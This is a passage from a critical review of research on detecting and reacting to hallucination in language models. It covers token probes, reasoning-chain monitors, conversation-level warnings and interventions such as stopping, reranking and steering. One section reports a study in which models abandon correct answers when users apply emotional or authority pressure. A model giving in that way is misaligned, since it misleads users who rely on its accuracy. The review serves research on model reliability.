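| Contain no hallucination | 651 |
| False alarms in these, at 1.2 each on average | about 780 |

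A user would see about nine false alarms in correct responses for every onset caught. These false alarms may cluster in some responses, because the detector's score changes slowly from token to token. Even so, a program that stopped the text at every alarm would cut off far more correct responses than false ones.

### Alarms that come too soon

The recurrent detector with CUSUM catches more onsets when its threshold is stricter, although a stricter threshold normally causes more misses. It catches 19% of onsets at one false alarm per 50 correct tokens, 24% at one per 100 and 32% at one per 200. In the example, the strictest setting would raise the number caught to about 112 and halve the false alarms.

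The scoring probably explains this. Itkin uses only the first alarm in each response and counts it as a miss if it comes before the error begins. A loose threshold produces many early alarms, and each one turns a response the detector might otherwise have caught into a miss. Some of these alarms could be real warnings, but the scoring counts them all as misses, so the study can't show whether the detector ever gives advance warning.

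The scoring is generous in the other direction, because it counts any first alarm after the onset as a catch, even if the false passage has ended and something else triggered the alarm. Some catches could therefore be luck. As a rough calculation, if responses were 126 tokens long, the average in the test set, with the onset in the middle, and alarms went off at random on one token in 100, the first alarm would come after the onset in about 25% of responses, with an average delay of about 28 tokens.

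Catching 24% of onsets therefore doesn't show that a detector works, and the linear detector's results look much like random alarms. But the recurrent detector seems to react to errors, because its average delay is 11.5 tokens rather than 28. The exact chance level depends on where the onsets fall, which Itkin doesn't report. A comparison with random alarms, like the one De Negri and colleagues made for repetitive loops, would show whether the detectors do better than chance.

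The delay may also be longer in live use, because some of the 33 measurements listed in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) depend on later text. One is the token's relative position in the response, which depends on the response's final length. Others come from the program that checks whether the source supports a sentence. It judges the whole sentence and gives every word the same score, so in "She won a state prize in 1951" the score for "She" depends on "1951". A live monitor would have to wait for the end of the sentence or do without these measurements. They could also make an alarm falsely seem early, if it sounded on "She" because of the words that follow.

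Many false passages end before an alarm that sounds 11 or 12 tokens after the error begins. By Itkin's count, about half of the false passages in RAGTruth are no more than five words long. Such an alarm can still stop the model from building on the error, but anyone reading the output as it is generated will already have seen the error.

Itkin also tried adding sample disagreement to the measurements. A Llama 2 model wrote each of its answers five more times, and a program scored how strongly the new versions contradicted each sentence of the original. By one estimate these scores added information, but the trained detector did no better with them. Counting misses, its average delay was 51.3 tokens without the scores and 52.6 with them, a difference within the noise. This failure is notable because sample disagreement was the best label-free signal that Spataru and colleagues found in biographies,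 although it concerns answers written from documents and only one way of combining the signals.

All of these numbers come from one collection of texts and one independent researcher. The ranking of the detectors may hold elsewhere, but Itkin warns that the specific values may not.

### Two claims of early warning

A signal from inside the model might show an error sooner than measurements of the text. Other researchers have built probes that flag invented names while a model generates text. Badu makes the strongest claim about timing. His detector, PoP, measures the cosine distance between a token's states in neighbouring layers. It combines these distances with a summary of all the layers and the change in that summary since the previous token. A small trained network then uses these inputs to compute a risk score for each token.

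The score crosses its threshold within 1.2 ± 0.4 tokens of the onset on average. Badu reports that 71.8% of the tokens the detector flags are wrong and that it flags 68.4% of the wrong ones, counting names and similar items. Stopping generation when the score crosses the threshold would avoid an average of 18.4 further tokens in hallucinated answers, which is why he calls PoP an early-warning monitor. Those tokens come after the error, so the warning is early only relative to the text that would have followed.

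The phrase "within 1.2 tokens" also doesn't specify whether the alarm comes before or after the error begins, and a gap that small is hard to distinguish from variation in where annotators mark the error's start. The most reasonable reading is that the signal coincides with the error.

The false-alarm rate implied by the reported precision depends on how common errors are. If one token in 20 were wrong, that precision would mean flagging about 1.4% of correct tokens, slightly higher than the rate in the example of 1,000 responses. Badu acknowledges that anyone using PoP to stop a model would need to monitor false interruptions.

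Itkin's results give some reason to doubt that internal states reveal errors this clearly at the level of single tokens. Itkin trained probes on the hidden states of two models that had written RAGTruth responses. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57 for detecting wrong tokens, and recurrent networks that read the whole response reached about 0.63. A smaller experiment on all 32 layers of one of the models did no better. These results don't directly contradict Badu's, because Badu mainly tests whether answers are factually correct, while RAGTruth's annotators marked departures from a document. But they suggest that PoP's timing needs an independent test on text with published onset labels.

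Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, claims that a model's internal activity can reveal a hallucination before it appears in the text. His detector, EigenTrack, collects the hidden states of the last 25 or 30 tokens and measures how their variation is spread over different directions. It compares this pattern with the Marchenko–Pastur law, a formula for the pattern that pure noise would produce. Ettori hypothesizes that activity is concentrated in a few directions when the model's output is well supported and looks more like noise when the model hallucinates. A recurrent network tracks these statistics across tokens and produces a risk score.

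In the main test, Llama-family models with 1 to 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages from HotpotQA. Half the time, Ettori replaced the question with one the passage couldn't answer. A larger model then judged whether each answer was a hallucination. EigenTrack's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.89, and it rose from chance to nearly its final level within the first few tokens. Ettori concludes that "hallucination isn't a sudden event" and that it can be detected before the error appears.

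The labels can't support this conclusion, because each answer has a single label and nobody marked the first wrong token. A short answer may well contain its error in the first few tokens, in which case the AUROC would rise at the same time as the error or after it. The detector could also have learned to recognise swapped questions that don't fit the passage, because the hidden states at the first token already reflect the question and the passage. That would give a useful estimate of risk, as probes that read only the prompt do, but it would not involve drift. A curve that rises at once and then stays level fits this explanation better than it fits an error that builds up as the model writes.

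### Reasoning chains

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before their final answer, which leaves more time for a warning between the first sign of trouble and the wrong conclusion. Delay is measured here in steps, and a step is often a whole sentence, so an alarm that counts as prompt can still come dozens of tokens after the first wrong word.

In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a detector that runs while the model is still generating its chain of thought. They collected more than 10,000 chains from three models and treated each sentence as a step. Claude 4.5 gave every step two labels. The first marks whether the step itself introduces something wrong or unsupported, and the second marks whether the reasoning up to that point has gone wrong. The second label can return to "correct" if the model notices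 and corrects its mistake.

Two probes estimate these labels from the hidden states. The step probe averages the states of the tokens in the current sentence, giving more weight to later tokens. The second probe uses the same average together with the step probe's score. Neither can run until the sentence is complete, so an alarm can sound no earlier than the end of the sentence that contains the error.

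The step probe separates wrong steps from right ones well, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.93. At a fixed threshold, however, it catches only about a third of the wrong steps in the first third of Llama-3.1-8B's chains, compared with over 80% in the last third. Precision stays at about 75% throughout. Early errors are the most useful to catch because the rest of the chain may build on them, but the probe misses most of them. Lu and colleagues suggest that early errors are rarer and leave weaker evidence.

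The second probe's score changes more slowly than the step probe's. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the model makes an error and then corrects it. The step probe's score drops soon after the correction, while the second probe's stays high through several correct steps. During training, Lu and colleagues penalise the second probe whenever its score is below the step probe's, to reduce its delay in reacting to new errors. They also plot eight measures of how the scores behave when errors begin and end, but they rescale all of them to run from 0 to 100, so the plots don't give a delay in steps.

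One of their headline results is that the method correctly identifies 78% of chains "as reasoning unfolds". This appears to be the accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B at the last step, when the chain is complete. About 73% of that model's final answers were wrong, so a detector that called every chain hallucinated would have scored nearly as well. The method did much better on a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with 88% accuracy when about half the answers were wrong.

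The labels also reflect some hindsight. Lu and colleagues used the correctness of the final answer to guide annotation, and they removed chains whose labels changed in ways they considered illogical. An early step might therefore be more likely to get a bad label if the chain ended in a wrong answer. If so, a high score at that step could partly reflect the difficulty of the question instead of an error in the step.

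In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) try to detect the first wrong step. They average the hidden states of each step into one vector and follow the path of these vectors through the reasoning chain. They measure how far each vector is from the correct ones, how fast the path is moving, and how sharply it turns. They expect correct reasoning to follow a fairly regular path and the first error to cause a sudden departure from it, so in theory this form of hidden-state drift appears at the step where the error occurs.

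Alvarez and Baheri use two detectors. The first, called the teacher, can't run on new text because it needs to know which steps are correct. It subtracts the average hidden state of a chain's correct steps from every step in that chain. If the second step is the first error, only one step is correct, so that step lies exactly at zero and every other step lies somewhere else. The labels alone then separate the correct step from the rest, whatever the hidden states contain. The effect is weaker in chains with more correct steps, but it makes the teacher's accuracy a poor guide to how much the hidden states reveal. They found that the teacher still works on other models and datasets, which is less surprising because it receives the labels there too.

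The second detector, the student, learns to imitate the teacher from the hidden states alone. It beats the detectors based on entropy, attention and simple probes on data like its training data, but its performance collapses on other models and datasets. It also reads the chain in both directions, so, as Alvarez and Baheri say, it can run only after the chain is finished. If the reasoning fails at step 7 of a 20-step chain, the student can report the failure only after step 20.

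Reading backwards makes this task easier, as it did for HALT, because later steps often depend on the error and can show where it began. On RAGTruth, Itkin's network had an AUROC of 0.80 when it read the tokens forwards and 0.84 when it read them in both directions, even though both versions used the measurements that draw on later tokens.

Alvarez and Baheri also prove that, under certain assumptions, the first alarm will probably fall on the first wrong step. The guarantee weakens with each correct step before the error, because each one could set off a false alarm. For instance, if every correct step had a 2% chance of setting off the alarm and the error itself always did, the guaranteed success rate would be 96% for an error at step 3 but only 60% for one at step 21. The proof counts any alarm before the error as a failure, as Itkin's scoring does. The proof also assumes that the error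 changes the hidden states noticeably. If it doesn't, no detector of this kind can be sure of finding it.

### The timings compared

The studies mark errors in different ways, so the timings in the table are not a ranking.

| Study | What the labels mark | When the signal appears | Lead time, coincidence or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snel and Oh | False passages, by people | At the first wrong token | Coincidence; earlier tokens untested |
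| Itkin | False passages, by people | 11.5 tokens after the onset, for the 24% caught | Delay; early alarms count as misses |
| Badu | Wrong names and similar items | Within about 1.2 tokens of the onset | Coincidence or a very short delay |
| Ettori | Whole answers, by a model | In the first few tokens of the answer | Unknown, since no onset is marked |
| Lu and colleagues | Each sentence, by a model | At the end of the wrong sentence or later | Delay, often a miss for early errors |
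| Alvarez and Baheri | First wrong step | After the whole chain is finished | Delay, with the error located in retrospect |

None of the six shows an alarm sounding before a false statement. The table leaves out Ruddell's 57-token window because that window ends when the model commits to an answer rather than at a labelled error, and the answer may have been right.

### The last words before an onset

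None of this proves that the text before an error is ordinary. Itkin's companion study comes closest to examining that question. It lines up more than 1,000 false passages at their first word and averages the measurements around that point. The clearest change is in the small language model's entropy, which jumps from 1.18 to 1.66 at the onset. Fewer words also overlap with the source there. The program that checks sentences against the source finds more contradiction, but the change is small and gradual.

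The results for the trained networks are less clear. The forward-reading network's average score rises from 0.42 just before the onset to 0.57 at the fifteenth word of the false passage. The first score doesn't mean a 42% chance of error, because training gave the rare wrong words extra weight. Itkin doesn't give the average for similar words in correct responses, so we can't tell whether 0.42 is unusually high. If it is, the model could already be drifting, responses with errors could be harder throughout, or the measurements of the current sentence may already reflect its false ending.

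In the same study, only 10% to 17% of alarms fall within three words of an onset, depending on the detector. The results also include a column headed "Early", with values between 28% and 42%, but the term isn't explained. Even if it means the share of onsets with an alarm shortly beforehand, these values wouldn't establish lead time. The linear detector, which is the least precise of the three, has the highest value, and the most precise detector has the lowest. Random alarms would produce the same pattern, since a detector that goes off more often is more likely to go off before an error by chance.

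RAGTruth's labels would allow a proper test. After removing the measurements that use later tokens, researchers could apply the position-matched comparison and the random-alarm baseline to the last 20 or so tokens before each error begins, using correct responses to the same prompts.

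## Drift over the turns of a conversation and between agents

A chatbot pauses between answers, so even one turn of warning would leave time to look something up or start again. The dozen-token delay that Itkin measured would hardly matter at this scale. But a long conversation can contain several bad answers, and a signal that only reacts to one will seem to predict the next.

### Bad answers in clusters

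*Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, a single-author preprint by Pendyala, makes the boldest claim of early warning across turns. The main data are 3,242 answers from 553 public conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled each answer as acceptable or as one of nine kinds of failure, and people agreed with 96% of the 250 labels they checked. The results don't separate hallucination from the other eight kinds of failure, which include not answering the question and leaving out too much.

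The warning signal comes from a simple classifier that takes the words of each prompt and answer as input and estimates how many of seven standards the answer fails. The standards include relevance, justification and completeness, but exclude factual accuracy because checking it would require outside knowledge. Pendyala combines three quantities into an instability score: how much worse the last few answers are than those over a longer stretch, the longest recent run of poor answers, and the largest recent decline on any one standard. Pendyala uses the score to sort turns into low, middle and high risk.

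The score predicted a failure within the next three turns with an AUROC of 0.806. A failure followed within three turns in 89.2% of high-risk cases and 38.2% of low-risk ones, a risk ratio of 2.33. A second way of defining the risk levels gave a ratio of 1.82. On held-out conversations, the significant ratios ranged from 1.19 to 1.70, but the tables for those conversations omit the three-turn horizon, which Pendyala had chosen in advance as the main one.

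These ratios don't show much about early warning, because 45.7% of all answers counted as failures. Even when the risk level had not just risen, a failure followed within three turns 69.8% of the time, so a program that intervened at every turn would be right about seven times in ten.

Clustering alone could produce the same ratio. Suppose the model fails on 80% of turns in half of all conversations, because the questions are hard, and on 10% of turns in the other half. Even if these rates stay constant throughout each conversation, a bad answer still predicts another one, because it probably came from a hard conversation.

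| | Failure within three turns of a bad sign | Of a good sign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendyala's main data (high or low risk) | 89% | 38% | 2.3 |
| Invented conversations without drift (bad or acceptable answer) | 91% | 40% | 2.3 |

Pendyala also found that the high-risk state lasted 3.76 turns on average, against 1.5 expected by chance. But each instability score covers several recent turns, and neighbouring scores share most of them, so the state would tend to persist even if answer quality varied at random.

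In 312 cases, Pendyala found that instability within a conversation was on average 0.072 higher in the five turns before a failure than in the five turns before those. Random shuffling rarely produced a rise that large (p = 0.0067). But the rise is tiny, at most about 7% of a standard deviation, because the score has a standard deviation of at least 1 on the training data.

The rise may also have little to do with the coming failure. If failures were independent, 95% of five-turn stretches would already contain one, so many of the turns "before failure" probably come after an earlier failure. The score may also start low because the short and long stretches it compares are the same during the first four turns, which makes two of its three quantities zero. The comparison needs ten turns before the failure, but the average conversation has fewer than six, so it covers only unusually long conversations.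 A better test would use only conversations with no failure so far, but Pendyala doesn't report one.

### Warnings before the first failure

In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) count only the first failure in each conversation, when the model abandons its correct answer. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, academic questions and kept the conversations that began with a correct answer. They then challenged the model up to eight times, for example with an emotional appeal or a supposed expert's opinion.

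Here the drift is in the user's messages. One measure is the cosine distance between each prompt and the previous one, another adds up these distances, and a third compares the new prompt with the conversation so far. Li and colleagues combined them with prompt length, subject, difficulty and the identity of the model in a survival model, a statistical method for estimating the time until an event. Their monitor uses it to estimate the risk of failure within the next two turns:

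```
risk at turn t  =  1 − S(t + 2) ÷ S(t)

S(t)            =  estimated chance of getting past turn t without a failure
```

The test covered 140 conversations, of which 88 failed.

| Monitor | Failing conversations flagged before the failure | Other conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Survival model | 76% | 19% |
| Drift threshold alone | 62% | 32% |

When the survival model flagged a failing conversation in time, its median lead was two turns. Luck probably doesn't explain this. Failing conversations end sooner, so random alarms that flagged 19% of the other conversations would have flagged only about 12% of the failing ones in time. The corresponding figure for the simple drift threshold is about 20%, still far below 62%. This is the clearest evidence of lead time across turns.

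It is less clear that drift explains the monitor's performance. The subject, the difficulty and the model's identity are known before the conversation begins, and Li and colleagues don't report how well a monitor would do with those alone. They also wrote the challenges from eight templates, so the distance between two prompts may mainly reflect which kind of pressure the user is applying. Even if drift does help, the monitor predicts when a model will give in to a user, which is a different problem from predicting when it will invent a fact unprompted.

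False alarms would also be a bigger burden in ordinary use, where fewer conversations fail. If 50 in 1,000 failed, the same rates would give 38 correct warnings and about 180 false ones.

An alarm can be close to a failure without giving advance warning of it. In *DialFork*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) generated service dialogues between two copies of a model, then replayed each one and gave the agent a corrupting instruction at a chosen turn. From that turn on, the agent might skip steps, repeat them or pursue the wrong goal. They call this procedural hallucination, but it isn't hallucination in the sense used here, because every sentence may be true.

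This design is useful because the corrupted dialogue is almost identical to the original up to the chosen turn, so an alarm before that turn can't be a real warning. Detectors that process one turn at a time flagged 93% to 95% of the corrupted dialogues and 12% to 16% of the sound ones. In the corrupted dialogues, the alarms were on average about two turns from the change. Burdisso and colleagues ignore direction when averaging these distances, so an alarm two turns early counts the same as one two turns late. In a study where the point of change is unknown, some of those early false alarms could be mistaken for real warnings.

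### Drift that builds up

Li and colleagues found that conversations with a greater total distance between successive prompts failed less often, the opposite of what we would expect if drift made errors more likely. They suggest that models adapt as a conversation moves on, while a sudden jump from one prompt to the next raises the risk.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Longer conversations have more turns over which to accumulate drift, so a statistical model that summarises whole conversations will tend to associate high totals with survival. The paper also reports a result in the opposite direction. In the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift, the median time to failure was 4.2 turns, while low-risk conversations lasted nearly the full eight.

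*Shadows in the Attention* reports that drift and hallucination increase together. The study tested six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA questions, adding relevant or irrelevant text over at least 15 rounds. It measured how far the models' hidden states and attention had moved, and concluded that drift levels off after about five to seven rounds. The paper argues that attention "locks" at that point and that the hallucinations become hard to correct.

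For attention, when the added text was relevant, the locking threshold is a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.69. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and, with natural logarithms, at most ln 2, or about 0.693.

| Round | Qwen2.5-7B | Falcon3-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6748 | 0.6741 | 0.6754 |
| 3 | 0.6861 | 0.6863 | 0.6863 |
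| 7 | 0.6897 | 0.6897 | 0.6897 |
| 15 | 0.6913 | 0.6912 | 0.6913 |
| Highest possible | 0.6931 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |

The divergence was already at 97% of its maximum in the first round, so it had almost no room to rise, and its levelling off doesn't show that anything in the model has locked. Three different models also agreed closely, which suggests that the measure mainly reflects the length of the text. As the text grows, more of the attention has to go to the new material. A second attention measure had the same values to four decimal places in the two Qwen models, although one has nearly five times as many parameters as the other.

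Hidden-state drift didn't consistently rise with hallucination either. When the added text was irrelevant, Falcon3-1B's drift fell from 0.363 to 0.241 over 15 rounds while its hallucination rate rose from 90% to 100%. With relevant text, its drift ended higher, at 0.372, but its hallucination rate was lower, at 90%.

There was also little opportunity for drift to come before the errors, because the models already hallucinated on 78% to 96% of the questions in the first round. When given irrelevant text, all six had reached 100% by the fifth round. The results compare average drift with average hallucination in the same round, so they don't show whether greater drift on a particular question predicts a wrong answer to it in a later round.

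The scores may be unreliable. From the seventh round on, all six models had the same similarity to the reference answers, 0.8228 with relevant text and 0.8119 with irrelevant text. Six models are unlikely to write answers that score identically to four decimal places. A likely explanation is that the program scored the added text, which was the same for every model, along with or instead of the answers. If the hallucination rates were computed from the same text, they may reflect the added text more than the models.

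### From one agent to the next

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors mostly diminished, rather than building up, when several models worked in sequence. Two or three models in turn answered questions on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model, or agent, saw the question and all the earlier answers. A program split every answer into claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on reference facts and another model's verdict.

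In the chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. But the published averages show that each position had its own model. GPT-5.3's overall average exactly matches the first agents' average, and LLaMA-3-70B's exactly matches the third agents', with DeepSeek-V3 in between. So the scores could have fallen because later agents correct earlier ones, or simply because LLaMA-3-70B gets lower scores.

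A separate experiment that varied the order of the models suggests that both are true. The final score was lowest (0.26 to 0.27) when LLaMA-3-70B came last and highest (0.33 to 0.34) when GPT-5.3 did. Even 0.34 is well below the 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it went first, so reading earlier answers apparently helped.

Jamshidi and colleagues scored factual accuracy separately, however, and it fell slightly along the chains of three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769. Of the claims they traced from one agent to the next, 35.2% were hallucinations that got corrected and only 7.3% were hallucinations that got worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% were correct until a later agent corrupted or removed them. Part of the improvement in the hallucination score therefore comes from agents leaving claims out.

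Jamshidi and colleagues call semantic drift "a major driver of hallucination propagation" because answers that had moved further from the prompt and its factual content tended to have higher hallucination scores. Easy subjects could account for some of this correlation, since answers about photosynthesis and DNA scored low on both measures. The averages for the agents don't follow the same pattern, as the second agents in chains of two had twice the average drift of all answers (0.523 against 0.262) but a slightly lower hallucination score (0.345 against 0.361).

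Jamshidi and colleagues also did not test whether drift comes before new false claims. To serve as a warning, drift would have to be high in the second agent's answer before a new false claim appeared in the third's, and predict that claim better than the errors already present do. They describe experiments that plant a false claim early in a chain, which could have shown how later agents respond to a known error, but they give no separate results for these experiments.

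## What can be done when the signal fires

A signal that fires late can still be useful if the program responds to it well. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the possible responses by what they change: the evidence the model uses, its hidden states, its token probabilities, the claims it has written, or the decision to answer at all. Any of these responses may remove errors, but it may also remove correct text and add computing time.

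### Stopping, rewriting and looking things up

Spataru and colleagues tested several ways of responding to the signal in biographies generated by LLaMa2-70B. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they make the drawbacks of each response easy to compare.

Three of the trials stop generation early. The first stops at the drift point, to show what a very well-timed stop could achieve. The second stops as soon as the end token, which a model uses to close a text, ranks among the five most likely next tokens. The third uses SelfCheck-BERTScore with three new samples and cuts the text just before the first sentence whose score is more than 50% above the opening sentence's.

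In reranking, the model writes five versions of each sentence, and the program keeps the one that agrees best with the samples, excluding any sentence already used. For retrieval, one worked example in the prompt taught LLaMa2 to query Atlas, a smaller model that looks up documents before it answers.

| Action | Facts per text | Share correct | Correct facts kept | Errors removed | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
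| None | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Stop at the drift point (needs labels) | 10.0 | 81.7% | 42% | 92% | 0.2 |
| Stop when the end token is in the top five | 14.5 | 58.0% | 43% | 75% | 0.5 |
| Stop when agreement falls | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46% | 82% | 8 |
| Rerank | 40.2 | 53.3% | 110% | 23% | 40 |
| Rerank, and stop when agreement falls | 17.1 | 67.2% | 59% | 77% | 19 |
| One retrieval call | 42.3 | 43.9% | 95% | 3% | 3 |
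| Unlimited retrieval calls | 19.4 | 54.4% | 48% | 68% | 1 |

Computing is relative to writing the biography once, and is only a rough guide because the published estimates have one significant figure. Most of the figures for errors removed, and the last four for correct facts kept, are calculated from the published counts. (Spataru and colleagues give 54% instead of 59% for reranking with stopping, because they compare it with the full reranked text.)

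Reranking alone removed errors and slightly increased the number of correct facts per biography, from 20 to about 21. No other action in the table did both, but reranking took roughly 40 times as much computing. Adding reranking to the agreement rule kept more correct facts than the rule alone at nearly the same accuracy, but took more than twice as much computing.

Retrieval failed partly because LLaMa2 generated questions where they were convenient rather than where it needed help. It also handled wrong answers from Atlas badly. Sometimes it finished the biography and then made up a paragraph about how the calls worked. With unlimited calls, 54 of the 500 texts contained no facts. Adding more examples to the prompt made the results worse. The biographies improved most when the model generated a simple question about almost every fact.

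The failure shows that a model needs to be able to use what it retrieves, including when the retrieved answer is wrong. Retrieval might still help if a good detector decided when to use it, since no drift alarm triggered any of these calls.

### How much of the gain comes from writing less

The agreement rule raised accuracy by 23 points, but any shorter text would show some of that gain, since the early facts in these biographies are more often correct. It is fairer to compare methods that leave about the same number of facts. The end-token rule left 14.5 facts with 58.0% accuracy, and the agreement rule left 13.4 with 67.6%. So choosing a better stopping place seems to add nearly ten points, while writing less may account for most of the other 13.

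The end-token rule isn't a completely blind cut, because the end token's rank may reflect how much the model has left to write. Cutting every biography after 13 facts would be a stricter control. Stopping at the drift point left 10.0 facts with 81.7% correct, while a stricter version of the agreement rule left 9.7 with 70.2% correct, so there is still room for improvement.

The agreement rule also has a weakness that doesn't show in the averages. It fires only when the score rises more than 50% above that of the opening sentence, and opening sentences about obscure people already tend to have high scores. If the opening sentence scores 0.7, a rise that large would take the score above 1, the top of the scale, so the rule could never fire. It may therefore fail to stop the text for some of the most obscure people.

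Stopping worked less well outside biographies. Spataru and colleagues had the same model write text on 5,000 Wikipedia topics and compared the results with the real articles on four automatic measures of accuracy. Each stopping rule improved two measures and worsened the other two. Reranking improved all four, though mostly by small amounts.

With a more accurate model, stopping early would also discard mostly true statements unless the signal were far more selective. In the LLaMa2 biographies, the agreement rule removed about one correct fact for every two errors. In the GPT-4o biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, about ten facts after the first sentence were correct for every one that was wrong.

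### Abstaining when a name looks invented

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector for invented entities, such as names, dates, quantities and citations, in long model-written answers. For training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and mark it as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84%. In a separate test with 904 planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

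One version of the detector is a linear probe on the hidden state in a late layer of the model. The other adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the earlier layers. These are the results for long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, with a threshold that flags one in ten supported entities.

| Detector | AUROC | Invented entities caught |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
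| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

These results are much better than those for token uncertainty, and the probe needs almost no extra computation because it runs as part of the model's normal calculation. But an answer with 20 genuine names and dates would still get two false flags on average.

This method detects a hallucination at or after its onset. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so a flag may not come until the last one. Obeso and colleagues designed the training to favour the most informative token, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". A flag on those digits can catch a wrong year as the model writes it, but can't warn of it beforehand.

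They then tried stopping answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. The program replaced each stopped answer with something like "I don't know". The table shows their rates for Llama-3.3-70B at a threshold of 0.5, converted to numbers per 1,000 questions. For comparison, the last row shows the calculated result of discarding the same number of answers at random.

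| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| Stop on a flag | 96 | 95 | 809 |
| Discard answers at random | 53 | 138 | 809 |

The monitor removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. This is clearly better than withholding answers at random, but errors fell mostly because the model answered far fewer questions. The other four models lost between 46% and 71% of their correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider the trade-off impractical for users who expect a system to be helpful as well as accurate.

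Because the answers are short, a probe that reads only the question might have done nearly as well. Long answers would better test a detector that works during writing, since the program could remove one doubtful name and keep the rest.

The adapters can also change the model they monitor. Llama-3.1-8B with adapters trained without any safeguard won only 36% of comparisons with the original model on general writing and reasoning tasks. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities raised this to 53%, with almost no loss in detection.

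### Pushing the model back towards the truth

If a probe can find the direction in a model's hidden states that separates wrong answers from right ones, moving the state along that direction might correct the answer. Researchers call this activation steering. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried it on seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. Using 500 trivia questions, they shifted the hidden state at one layer by up to three standard deviations in either direction, just before the model began its answer.

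The probes detected errors moderately well in the larger models, with AUROCs up to 0.73. But steering corrected none of the roughly 2,400 wrong answers the models gave, at any strength.

A rate of exactly zero is hard to believe. Roy and colleagues also report zero when the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, where resampling alone should correct some wrong answers. In Akarlar's patching experiment, rerunning the prompt without a patch gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. The steering code or the scoring may have been faulty, which a control run without steering could have revealed.

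Even a sound test might have found few corrections. If a model never learned that Edda Varnholt died in Graz, shifting its state along a "truth" direction can't supply that fact. The shift might get the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as successes. They also shifted the state at only one position and layer, and acknowledge that broader interventions might work. Because detecting an error doesn't supply the missing fact, they recommend for now that the model abstain or retrieve information when the signal fires.

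Some errors won't trigger any action, because the model's internal activity looks like it does when the model recalls a fact. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish between two kinds of false answer. A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" has little information about her to draw on. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a real association between him and the city, but one that isn't about his birthplace.

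Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, probes distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUROCs for associated errors were only 0.58 to 0.69.

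Training the model to decline questions it would get wrong ran into the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors. It declined 28% of questions that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had originally answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for questions that led to them only to 33%.

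Associated errors were most common for well-known subjects, where they made up 14% of answers, compared with 1% for the least-known subjects. An alarm that relies on hidden states may therefore be least useful for the subjects people ask about most. The experiments used short completions, so the proportions may differ in long texts.

### Choosing a different word

A program can also intervene as the model chooses each token. In *Curing Semantic Drift*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) did this for models that describe pictures. They argue that a model often has a suitable word among its leading candidates but picks one that merely sounds likely after the preceding words. In their example, the text's fit with the picture drops sharply as the hallucination begins.

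One method uses CLIP, a separate model that turns pictures and texts into comparable vectors. For each of the likeliest next words, the program measures how similar the picture is to the word alone and to the word together with the last few words. It compares the average of these two similarities with a baseline, the recent text's usual similarity to the picture, and adjusts the word's logit, the raw score that determines its probability.

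```
visual score  =  average of the candidate's two similarities
advantage     =  (visual score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)
strength      =  α × (1 − baseline)²
new logit     =  old logit × exp( strength × sigmoid(advantage) )
```

The sigmoid converts the advantage into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the maximum strength. Chen and colleagues describe this as intervening when drift happens, but the formula adjusts the candidates at every token, and does so more strongly when the recent text fits the picture badly. If the baseline fell from 0.30 to 0.20, for instance, the strength would rise by about 31%, so the method may work more like a constant correction than a response to a warning.

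They tested it on descriptions of 500 photographs, with a limit of 64 or 512 tokens. The figures are the percentages of descriptions that mention an object not in the photograph.

| Model | 64 tokens, without and with | 512 tokens, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.2 → 20.9 | 52.3 → 38.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 31.3 → 25.4 | 56.2 → 51.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 25.5 → 22.3 | 35.2 → 31.6 |

Every model improved. If the method worked by countering drift, it should help more in long descriptions, and Chen and colleagues say it does. This is true of LLaVA-1.5, where the proportional reduction grew from 17% to 27%, but the reduction shrank from 19% to 8% for InstructBLIP and shrank slightly for MiniGPT-4.

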